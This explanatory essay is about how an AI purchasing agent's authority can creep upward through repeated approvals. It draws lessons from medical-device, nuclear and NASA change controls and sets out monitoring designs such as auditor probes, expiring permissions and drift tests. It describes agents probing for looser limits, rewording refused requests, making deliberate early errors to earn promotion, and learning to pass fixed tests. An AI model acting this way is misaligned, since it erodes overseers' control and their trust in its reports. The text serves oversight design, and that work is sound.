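The Baseline rule failed when quality alternately rose and fell. The original version was poor, with both measures near 70 percent. Proposals improved for fifteen rounds, then got worse for ten, better for ten, and so on. Any version that was acceptable compared with the original could pass, so the rule allowed the developer to lose its earlier improvements.

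| Rule | Sensitivity after steady decline | After rises and falls | After large improvements | Average during large improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 80.2% | 77.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 80.3% | 77.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, with a budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 80.1% | 75.3% |

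The Reset rule did best in the second simulation. Feng and colleagues say it beat the budgeted rule because it permits a higher error rate per test, which makes any change easier to approve. It probably avoided drifting downward because the declining proposals offered no gain on either measure. In the first simulation, each loss was acceptable because it came with a smaller gain. Comparing each new version with every approved version prevents both kinds of decline, because the new version must stay within 5 points of the best result so far on each measure.

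This protection can also delay real improvements. In another simulation, every proposal was 4 points better on both measures than the version in use. According to the paper's text, a variant of the budgeted rule ended 4 percent behind the Reset rule, but the table of results shows all the rules that allowed changes finishing at about 80 percent. However, the average over the twenty rounds was nearly 2 points lower under the budgeted rule than under Reset, so patients would have got the better versions later.

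The variant lets a company earn more budget by proving that a new version is better than the previous benchmark. Feng and colleagues chose not to reward the number of approvals, because a company could inflate it by alternating between two versions that are each acceptable when compared with the other. A scheme that lets a purchasing agent earn autonomy has the same loophole if it counts approvals, since the agent can get them by submitting easy orders.

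All these results assume that patients stay the same over time. When the simulated patients changed so that the better version in one period was the worse one in another, the budgeted rule ended near 63 percent, while the original version, left unchanged, scored 77 percent. Feng's follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), looks for methods that handle such changes.

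### Budgets that never run out

An error budget can also cover an unlimited series of proposals if each one gets a smaller share than the last. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, give the rth proposal an error allowance of

6B / (π²r²)

where B is the total budget. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, the allowances never sum to more than B. They set B at 0.004, so the first proposal got about 0.0024 and the tenth about 0.000024.

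Sun and colleagues tested this on an AI system that decides whether a drug product delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as a reference product. The language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten updates in each of twenty runs. The system was allowed to declare two different products equivalent at most 5 percent of the time. That error rate never exceeded 4.5 percent with the budget and with every update measured against the same fixed standard. It reached 9.8 percent under a rule that accepted any update shown to detect more true equivalences than the current version. In a second task, deciding whether to launch new features in a shopping app, the corresponding figures were 4.4 and 81.7 percent.

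The second rule did not check for false claims, and its failure came at least partly from that omission, not just from comparing with the current version. A reviewer who asks only whether a change is an improvement can make the same mistake. The budgeted system still achieved 82 percent of the statistical power of an ideal selection of updates in the first task and 96 percent in the second.

The budget is practical because a computer can simulate as many new drug studies as the test needs. Reusing the same simulated studies for every update would take less computation, but in four of the twenty runs of the first task, it let through a version with an excessive error rate. FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software* describes a project with Feng on how to reuse one benchmark safely, since collecting new patient data for every small change is often impractical.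 Testing is harder for a finance department than in either of these cases, because it can't simulate a supplier that takes a deposit and disappears.

### Equivalence to an earlier device

US medical device law lets approvals form long chains. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer can market a device by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the *predicate*. The predicate may itself have reached the market by being shown equivalent to an older device. By the end of 2024, according to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, the FDA had passed 95,147 devices through 510(k) or De Novo, a route for new kinds of device with no predicate.

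If device B is substantially equivalent to A, and C to B, C may still be too different from A. The manufacturer also proposes the predicate, so it can choose the newest device, however far the chain has moved from the original, or an older, weaker one after better devices have arrived. This combines the weaknesses of the Reset and Baseline rules. Still, devices don't have to get worse along the chain, and manufacturers often have commercial reasons to improve them.

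China's regulator uses a more stable reference point for some AI devices. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* explains that a model retrained on new data needs a new review only if its performance differs by a statistically significant amount from that of the last registered version. Minor changes don't alter the registration, so after a tenth minor change the model is still compared with the registered version rather than with the version produced by the ninth.

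The word "significant" is the weak point, because a small test makes a change look minor. If the manufacturer tests the old and new versions on separate groups of 200 patients, a fall in sensitivity from 79 to 72 percent would usually go undetected. A non-inferiority test reverses the burden, because a manufacturer that tests too few patients cannot show that the loss is within the margin.

### Changes to nuclear plants

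The operator of a US nuclear plant has discretion much like the purchasing agent's. Under 10 CFR 50.59, it can change the plant without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if the change stays below several thresholds. For example, the change must not cause "more than a minimal increase" in how often certain accidents happen. Operators judge this mainly by engineering analysis. But the word "minimal", like "unusual", leaves open what happens after fifty such increases.

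In July 2026 the NRC proposed, in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, to let operators use calculated risk as well. A letter from the agency's advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), gives the figures. A single change would have to add less than 1 in 2 million per year to a reactor's chance of core damage and leave the total below 1 in 10,000. Similar limits would apply to large releases of radioactive material.

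Both limits are necessary. If only the limit on single changes existed, a reactor's operator could keep adding risk in small amounts forever. For a reactor whose yearly chance of core damage starts at 1 in 50,000, the ceiling stops this after about 160 changes of the largest permitted size, when the risk is five times what it was. The ceiling therefore protects the public from an unacceptable reactor but does not preserve the safety of an unusually good one. The Baseline rule had the same weakness when the original software was poor.

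For changes that do need approval, the NRC's guidance, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), links the size of the change to the total and sets out three ranges.

| Added yearly chance of core damage | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers it without requiring a figure for total risk, unless there are signs that the total is well above 1 in 10,000 |
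| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

Under the guidance, decision-makers should also track the cumulative effect of changes, and the operator's risk model should include earlier ones. An operator may combine several changes in one request but must assess them both separately and together. It may not use a reduction in risk from an unlikely event, such as an earthquake, to offset an increase in risk from a fairly likely one, such as a broken steam generator tube. Feng's declining software shows why this restriction is useful, since each loss was approved with the help of a smaller gain elsewhere. An operator that later modifies part of an approved package must show that the package is still acceptable, and Boeing's expansion of MCAS would have fared poorly under a similar requirement.

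When NRC staff decide on a request, they treat the boundaries between the ranges as approximate and review the request more intensively the closer it comes to a boundary. When operators approve their own changes, the figures are strict limits. The same division would suit the purchasing company. The payment system can enforce an exact ceiling on what the agent does alone, while the manager uses judgement on the rest and reads requests near a boundary more carefully.

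### Reference points for the purchasing agent

Suppose the company allows new prepayments to exceed the reference point by up to 10 percent. The table shows two cases. In the first, the agent keeps asking for 8 percent more. In the second, the company cuts its standard from $10,000 to $4,000 after a fraud, and the manager then approves an order for $4,000.

| Reference point | The agent climbs from $10,000 | The company cuts its standard to $4,000 |
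|---|---|---|
| Last approved order | All thirty requests pass, up to $100,600 | $4,400 passes, and the climb can start again |
| Original standard | Only the first request passes | $11,000 passes |
| Every standard so far | Only the first request passes | Nothing above $4,400 passes |

Comparing each new proposal with every earlier standard is the safest choice, but it can only make the limit stricter. That suits software, where higher sensitivity is always welcome if nothing else gets worse. But a smaller prepayment is not always better, and a company that followed this rule could never raise its prepayment limit above the one it set in its most cautious month.

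A more workable rule is to change the reference point only through a decision about the standard itself, never by approving an order. If the finance director raises the standard to $15,000 after comparing that figure with the old one, the manager measures later orders against $15,000. If she then approves one order for $16,000, the manager still measures the next order against $15,000.

The original standard may itself be poorly justified. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* points out that a non-inferiority trial makes sense only if good evidence supports the treatment used for comparison. If $10,000 was a guess, holding to it prevents drift but doesn't correct any error in the guess. Prices also change, much as Feng's patients did, so the company should restate an old dollar limit in current prices before comparing new proposals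 with it.

An error budget is harder to transfer because the manager, unlike a statistician running a test, can't choose her error rate. The company can instead limit how many risky proposals she sees. If she mistakenly approves 5 percent of excessive orders, four such orders use up a budget of 0.2 expected mistakes. At the 40 percent error rate in Yan's experiment, a single excessive order would exceed that budget, and the company would need a better reviewer before a quota could help. Since nobody knows in advance which orders are excessive, the quota has to cover all orders near the limit, including honest probes.

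A budget for cumulative change is simpler. The company could cap the total it has prepaid for goods that have not arrived, say at $60,000. The agent then gains nothing by splitting an order, and each delivery frees part of the budget. The cap also limits how much the company would lose if every supplier failed at once. It does not stop the agent from putting the whole $60,000 into one bad supplier, so the company still needs a limit on single orders.

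### When discretion has no single number

Some kinds of discretion can't be measured in dollars. Over a year, the agent might gain permission to read suppliers' emails, change delivery addresses and sign contracts. Each permission may look small beside the ones it already has, but there is no obvious unit for adding them up.

Expected loss is one candidate. The company would estimate how likely each permission is to cause harm, multiply by the size of the loss, and add the results, roughly as a nuclear operator does for core damage. This puts very different permissions on one scale. But nobody has data on purchasing agents comparable to the decades of data nuclear engineers have on pumps and valves. The NRC also proposes to accept an operator's risk model for this purpose only if it has accepted the model in an earlier application. A company should be at least as wary of estimates from the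 agent itself.

The company could also set a separate margin for each of several measures, such as the largest possible loss, the time before a person would notice a mistake, and the share of actions that someone could undo. To prevent the kind of decline in Feng's first simulation, it would compare each measure with a fixed standard and would not let an improvement on one offset a worse result on another.

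Some important features can't be measured even roughly. For these, the NRC's guidance lists seven considerations, which the operator assesses one by one and then together, using the plant's existing licence conditions as the reference point. They include keeping a reasonable balance between layers of protection and not relying too heavily on procedures to make up for weaker equipment. For the purchasing agent, the latter would rule out replacing a block in the payment system with a promise that someone will check the orders every Friday. A written description of how the controls worked in January would give the reviewer a definite baseline, though two reviewers might still disagree about what counts as relying too heavily on procedures.

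A list of test actions gives a cruder but more repeatable measure. The company lists a hundred actions the agent might try, including several that nobody would want it to take on its own, and counts how many the agent's current permissions allow. Suppose the count was 12 in January. Permission to reorder printer paper might raise it to 13, while permission to run any command starting with "python" might raise it to 60. All actions count equally unless the company weights them by seriousness, but the count would immediately reveal an overly broad permission.

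To detect a change in what the manager approves, which counting permissions does not reveal, the company can mix some of January's orders, with the names and dates altered, into her current work and count how many of her decisions have changed. It should keep both sets of tests away from the agent and regularly replace them with new cases of the same kinds, since Sun's results suggest that a proposer can learn to pass a fixed test without meeting the standard it is meant to measure.

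The list also has to grow when the agent gets new abilities. Sun and colleagues' system adds test scenarios whenever an update uses a new kind of information. If the agent learns to sign contracts, the company should add contract-signing to the list, then use the longer list to recount January's permissions and count today's. Otherwise it can't tell whether a higher count means the agent has gained discretion or only that the list now covers more of what it could always do.

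## Reviews that answer a probe without widening the limit

A fixed reference point shows the manager how far a request has moved from the original standard. It does not show whether she would approve $35,000 for a new supplier, so someone still has to ask her. Several review designs let her answer without giving the agent new authority, or at least without giving it lasting authority. Each design counters at least one of the four premises of the argument for erosion: that reviewers approve some proposals at the edge, that approvals move the edge outward, that the proposer aims at the new edge, and that nothing moves the edge back.

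### Questions that authorize nothing

The agent can ask the manager a hypothetical question, and no money moves if she says yes. Similarly, a medical device maker that wants approval for future changes to its software can first show the FDA a draft plan in a "Pre-Submission". According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reviewers comment on whether the changes are suitable and what evidence they would need, but they authorize nothing at that stage.

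Since a mistaken yes costs nothing here, an honest agent can find the limit by halving instead of creeping.

Asking hypothetical questions only partly keeps approvals from moving the edge. A manager who said yes to a hypothetical order in March may feel inconsistent if she refuses the real one in April, and seeing large figures may make them look more normal whatever she answers. People can also be more generous when nothing is at stake. If she says yes to 70 percent of hypothetical $35,000 orders but approves 40 percent of real ones, an estimate of the edge based on her hypothetical answers will be too high.

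An auditor can get a more realistic answer by writing the probe instead of leaving it to the agent. The auditor drafts a believable $35,000 order, adds it to the manager's queue without marking it as a test, and sets the payment system to hold the payment if she approves it. The agent sees neither the order nor the verdict, so it can't base its next request on what she approved. If she approves an order well past the limit, the auditor can tell her the next day, months before she would learn the same lesson from a lost deposit.

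Test orders take time to write. Staff may also resent them, so the company should tell the manager that some orders are tests without saying which. The tests stop working if she learns to spot them, perhaps because no colleague ever calls to ask where the parts are. The auditor also has to use them sparingly and vary the amounts, since a run of large test orders could change what the manager considers large.

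Sometimes the only way to find out whether a new supplier delivers, for instance, is to place a real order. The manager can approve the order on the understanding that it sets no precedent. The software should then store the approval in a log that only auditors read, and keep refused probes in the file that agents and later managers search.

The manager will still remember what she approved, and so will the agent unless the company clears its memory. A "just this once" approval is also easier to give, because someone who would have hesitated to set a precedent at $35,000 no longer has that reason to refuse. The company may then end up with more approvals past the limit than before. A quota of, say, two such orders a quarter would cap the number.

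### Permissions that end

A standing permission lasts until someone removes it, and many accumulated in the space shuttle programme. NASA could issue a waiver to fly with a part that did not meet a requirement. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) counted 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and its crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than 36 percent of those waivers had gone ten years without a review.

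*NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (Kelly, 2005) reports that NASA spent two years after the accident reviewing all its shuttle waivers and cut them from nearly 6,000 to about 500. Thousands covered parts that no longer flew, systems engineers had since redesigned, or procedures that no longer applied. So most of the old waivers were probably harmless, but they made it hard for managers to see the ones that mattered.

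If written permissions expire, the premise that nothing moves the edge back no longer holds for them, but they then have to be renewed. A company with 120 standing permissions, each lasting 90 days, has to consider about 490 renewals a year, or roughly two every working day. A renewal request is one more approval prompt, and a busy manager may accept it as automatically as the others.

The company can reduce the manager's load by letting unused permissions lapse automatically. If the agent used only 30 of the 120 permissions in the past quarter, she has about 30 renewals a quarter, or 120 a year, and the software can show her what the agent did under each one. When a permission lapses, the agent should go back to asking for approval each time, so that the manager doesn't have to renew the permission just to get the parts.

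Expiry does nothing about what the manager has got used to approving.

A whole trial can have an end date too. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed "regulatory sandboxes" for medical devices, in which a manufacturer and a regulator test a new kind of product for a limited time under an agreed plan. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea but notes that a sandbox can't authorize a technology on a large scale. Its value depends on whether policymakers use the results to change the rules for everyone. A company's trial of extra discretion for an AI agent can fail in the same way if it ends on schedule and nobody reviews the results.

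### Who may change the limit

Shortly before *Columbia*'s last launch, tests showed that several of the rings that attached the boosters to the fuel tank were much weaker than NASA's rules allowed. The rules required a safety factor of 1.4, meaning that a ring had to withstand 1.4 times the greatest load NASA expected. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *A Look Ahead* (2003), the chair of the External Tanking Meeting lowered the factor to 1.25 after a cursory briefing, to keep the launch on schedule. The rings did not cause the accident.

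The board proposed an independent technical authority because, in the words of board member Stephen Turcotte, "the programme should not be deciding its own margins" (quoted by Graham Warwick in FlightGlobal). The board had found a similar arrangement in the US Navy's submarine safety programme, where a manager who wanted to adapt a requirement needed consent from both the body that owned it and the body that verified compliance.

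In the purchasing company, only the finance director could change the ceiling or the written criteria. The manager's approvals under those rules could still drift, so the director would have to check them separately.

Some evidence suggests that independence helps. The board describes the Aerospace Corporation, which verifies that US Air Force rockets are ready to launch and is under no cost or schedule pressure. Rockets launched with its involvement failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent in the commercial sector. The board credits the verification process, but the two groups probably differed in other ways, such as their rockets and budgets, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to verification.

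A director with no stake in the production schedule may be too strict, so the company could have the director review a sample of refused orders twice a year. The arrangement also fails if the director knows only what the agent and the manager report, as NASA's headquarters found.

### After a refusal

An agent refused without a reason learns only that the order was too large or wrong in some other way. If the manager says she would have stopped at $30,000, the agent learns from one refusal what it would need seven proposals to find by halving. If she says that the company knows nothing about the supplier, the agent can look for a reference instead of proposing a slightly smaller amount. Reasons therefore weaken the premise that the proposer aims at the new edge, and they also make a refusal easier for later reviewers to apply.

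Reasons take time to write, and an agent that aims only for approval can exploit them. The manager can reduce that risk by asking for something the agent can't write itself, such as direct confirmation from the colleague who knows the supplier.

The company then has to decide how often the agent may try again. Suppose the manager mistakenly approves 5 percent of bad orders and refuses 10 percent of sound ones, and her verdict on a repeated order doesn't depend on her earlier verdicts on it.

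| Attempts allowed | Bad orders that eventually pass | Sound orders that never pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | Almost none |

One resubmission rescues nearly all the sound orders, and further attempts mostly help bad ones. A sensible rule would allow one resubmission, require it to include a new fact, and show the earlier refusal to whoever reviews the order. Showing the refusal stops the agent from quietly taking a refused order to a more lenient manager. The rule reduces how many proposals past the limit are approved, which none of the other designs does directly.

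It is hard to tell what counts as the same order. An agent can reword the request, switch to a near-identical supplier or propose a lease instead of a purchase. Software that matches requests by the need they serve, such as the same machine for the same production line, will catch more of these repeats than software that compares wording. It will also hold up some new requests, which a person will have to review.

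### Changes agreed in advance

A *predetermined change control plan* lets the maker of an AI medical device get approval for certain future changes along with the device. In its current guidance, from August 2025, FDA recommends that the plan describe the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. A change that follows the plan needs no new application. The guidance also covers when a change still needs one, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025) in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

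Under the December 2024 version, such a plan should contain only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test against criteria set beforehand, and the device must keep its original intended use. A maker that wants to alter the plan itself will generally need a new application. FDA recommends marking the alterations on the authorized text where practicable, so that its reviewers can compare the old and new versions.

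One example is Fibresolve, IMVARIA's program for examining chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Under its plan, IMVARIA produced a second version that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, tested it against the originally authorized version on the same 300 patients. The plan had required that neither sensitivity nor specificity fall by more than 10 percentage points. Sensitivity rose from 41.0 to 44.6 percent and specificity from 86.6 to 88.0 percent. These gains could be due to chance, but the results ruled out a loss of 10 points.

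Ten points is a wide margin for a program that finds 41 percent of cases, but comparing with the original version at least stops such losses from adding up.

This approach works against two premises at once. The maker has to list its changes before it knows how the regulator will react to any of them, so it can't aim each one at whatever has just passed. And when a competitor claims that its own device is equivalent to one with a plan, FDA requires a comparison with the version it cleared before any changes under the plan. The modified version becomes a valid comparison only after FDA has cleared it in a later application. (At that point, however, FDA does not intend to recheck changes that followed the plan, so the decision to move the reference point takes them partly on trust.)

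The main drawback is that someone has to foresee the changes. Freyer and colleagues note that makers of innovative AI devices often can't, and that these plans don't suit systems that keep learning in use. Of the 168 AI devices that FDA authorized in 2024, 28 had a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The share may be low partly because the final guidance came out only that December.

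The purchasing company could write its own plan. In January it might decide to raise the prepayment ceiling from $10,000 to $13,000 once twenty prepayments have ended in delivery, and to $16,000 after twenty more at the higher level. Any further increase would need a new decision. The plan would be worthless if it said that the ceiling "may rise as experience allows", because that wording can be stretched as easily as "nothing unusual".

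### Promotion on evidence

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a more general scheme in which an agent earns authority separately for each skill. The agent starts by only observing, then writes drafts that a person reviews in full, then produces work that a person must approve before it takes effect, and finally acts alone while people handle exceptions.

After the early stages, an agent can be promoted only if the share of its outputs that a person had to correct is below a fixed ceiling and lower than it was three batches earlier. If the company has an automatic quality score, enough outputs must also pass it. Even then, a person has to authorize the promotion on the record. The system lowers the agent's level without anyone's consent when the correction rate gets too high or the work becomes too unfamiliar, and the agent can regain the level only by qualifying again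 and getting a new authorization.

A run of approvals therefore can't widen the agent's discretion by itself, and the discretion can also be narrowed again. But the evidence depends on how reliably the reviewer catches mistakes. Suppose the manager corrects 10 of the agent's first 50 orders and only 2 of the 50 it submits three batches later. The agent may have improved, or it may still be making 10 mistakes per batch while the manager catches only 2 of them.

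Weber and Taneja recognize this problem and recommend "periodic seeded checks", which could mean planting faulty orders to see whether the reviewer notices. If the manager catches 4 of 20 planted faults, her catch rate is about 20 percent. Dividing the 4 percent correction rate by this catch rate gives a true fault rate of about 20 percent, so the agent has not improved. The estimate is rough because it rests on 20 planted faults, but it would be enough to stop the promotion.

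An agent that needs no corrections from the beginning can't do better three batches later, so it never meets the requirement for improvement. An agent seeking authority could meet it by deliberately making a few early mistakes and then stopping. The company could fix this by dropping the requirement for agents that are already well below the ceiling.

Collecting the evidence can also be slow. With batches of 50, an agent needs 200 orders of one kind before its first promotion under the rule, which takes nearly four years at one prepayment a week. Batches of ten would cut the wait to about nine months, but then one mistake changes the correction rate by ten percentage points.

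Automatic demotion is weakest at the highest level, where people step in only for exceptions and so make few corrections even if the agent is doing badly. The company therefore has to rely mostly on automatic monitoring at that level. Weber and Taneja's small pilot used a language model to judge the quality of answers to 40 to 60 prompts in each condition. It did not test whether their rule promotes the right agents.

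### Giving the manager her old cases again

The company can test for drift by repeating some of January's orders, but it has to allow for chance.

An auditor picks forty of the orders, most of them close to where the manager drew the line at the time, and disguises them. Over two months, the auditor mixes them unmarked into her queue, about one per working day, and the payment system holds any she approves. Each order should contain only the facts she had in January, with the amounts in current prices. A supplier that was unknown then must still look unknown.

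Suppose 27 of her verdicts stay the same, 11 change from no to yes, and 2 change from yes to no. The 13 changes alone do not show drift, because people are inconsistent. If all forty orders had been exactly at her edge, where she approves half, about twenty verdicts would change by chance. But chance should produce roughly equal numbers of changes in each direction.

The *sign test* measures how surprising the imbalance is. It treats each changed verdict as a coin toss and asks how often 13 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 11 to 2:

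2 × (1 + 13 + 78) / 2¹³ = 184 / 8,192 ≈ 0.022

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get none, one or two changes of the rarer kind. Doubling the total makes the test two-sided, so it also includes an equally uneven split toward refusal. If there were no drift, a result this lopsided would occur about 2 percent of the time, so this is fairly good evidence that she has become more lenient. A split of 10 to 3 would occur about 9 percent of the time and would leave much more doubt.

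The auditor must choose which orders to send back by size and type, not by how the reviewer decided them. If the auditor sent back only orders the reviewer had refused, any changed decision would be from no to yes. A borderline order that she refused in January has an even chance of passing now, even if nothing about her has changed.

Frequent testing brings false alarms. If the company repeats the test every month and reacts to any result that had less than a 5 percent probability of occurring by chance, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year could be as high as 46 percent. It should set a stricter threshold or test less often. An AI reviewer is easier to check than a human one, because the company can run the old cases on it many times without it remembering them, and can compare it with a saved copy of January's version.

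### Movement is not error

A significant sign test shows that the manager's verdicts have shifted, but not that they have got worse. She may have learned from thirty punctual deliveries that she was too cautious in January.

The test doesn't identify the cause either. When an agent's measured quality changes, Weber and Taneja's system is meant to determine whether the person's method has evolved, the agent has got worse, or the criteria have shifted, because each calls for a different response. The purchasing company could investigate the cause by asking a second manager, who judged the same forty orders in January and hasn't reviewed the agent's requests since, to judge them again. If her verdicts have also changed, the cause is probably something that affected both managers, such as better news about suppliers in general. If they haven't, the first manager's experience with the agent is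 the more likely explanation.

Nobody knows how the 11 newly approved orders would have turned out, because she refused them in January. The company can look at similar orders it has approved since then, or place small trial orders with similar suppliers.

The two versions of Fibresolve show that accuracy can change without an overall shift in verdicts. They disagreed about 10 of the 300 patients. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues used McNemar's exact test, which amounts to a sign test on the changed verdicts, and found no sign of a shift in either direction. Each version had flagged 63 patients, so five verdicts must have changed in each direction. Yet the accuracy figures imply that eight of the ten changes corrected a wrong verdict. The researchers could calculate accuracy because doctors had already established each patient's diagnosis, mostly from lung tissue.

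The sign test could also miss changes in the manager's verdicts that offset each other. For example, she might become more lenient about amounts and stricter about paperwork. The auditor should therefore read the changed cases as well as count them.

### What the requests reveal about the agent

Drift in the manager's decisions can make a cautious learner look like an agent trying to expand its discretion. Suppose an agent sends an order only if it expects at least a 95 percent chance of approval. In the earlier example, the manager approved nine in ten orders at $26,000 and half at $30,000. A smooth curve through those points reaches 95 percent at about $24,600. If the curve doesn't shift, the agent gradually raises its orders to about that amount and stops.

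If each approval makes the manager more lenient, the 95 percent point rises and the agent's requests rise with it. They grow month after month with hardly a refusal, and may keep growing until the company has no use for larger orders. An agent patiently trying to expand its limit would produce the same pattern, so an auditor who saw only the requests might blame the agent's ambition for growth that came from the manager's increasing leniency.

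The old cases help distinguish these explanations. If her verdicts on them have not changed and the agent keeps pushing past $24,600, the agent is less cautious than supposed. If her verdicts have changed, a steady climb is weak evidence of the agent's aims, and the company should deal with the drift in her verdicts before judging those aims.

The company can also tell the agent what the limit is, so that an agent probing only to learn the limit has no reason to continue. Suppose the manager tells the agent that her limit for new suppliers is $30,000 until the end of June. If the agent keeps sending orders for $33,000 in May, either the business needs something at that price, which the company can check, or the agent is trying to get the limit changed.

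Resubmissions give further evidence if the refusals came with reasons. The auditor can take twenty orders that the manager refused because nobody knew the supplier, and count how many were resubmitted with a reference and how many with only a better-written justification. Many rewritten justifications would suggest that the agent is trying to persuade the manager without fixing the problem. A low count is only weak reassurance, because an agent that has learned which orders to avoid will have few refusals to respond to.

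### Designs against premises

The table shows which premises of the argument for erosion each design works against. An empty cell means the design has little direct effect on that premise.

| Design | Reviewers approve some proposals at the edge | Approvals move the edge | The proposer aims at the new edge | Nothing moves the edge back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical questions | | Partly, if she doesn't feel bound | | |
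| Probes written by an auditor | | Partly, since no precedent remains | Yes, because the agent never sees the verdict | Yes, if the auditor reports her mistakes |
| Verdicts without precedent | May make approval easier | Partly, since she still remembers | Partly, if the agent forgets | |
| Permissions that expire | | | | Yes, for written permissions |
| Separate authority over limits | | Yes, for the written limit | | Only if it also lowers limits |
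| Reasons with refusals | | Partly, by giving later reviewers refusals to apply | Partly, by pointing to a fault to fix | |
| One resubmission, with new facts | Yes, by reducing mistaken approvals | | Partly, by limiting repeated attempts | |
| Changes agreed in advance | | Yes, if the reference point stays fixed | Yes, within the plan | |
| Promotion on evidence | | Yes, for the agent's discretion | | Yes, through automatic demotion |
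| Old cases in the queue | | | | Only if someone acts on the result |
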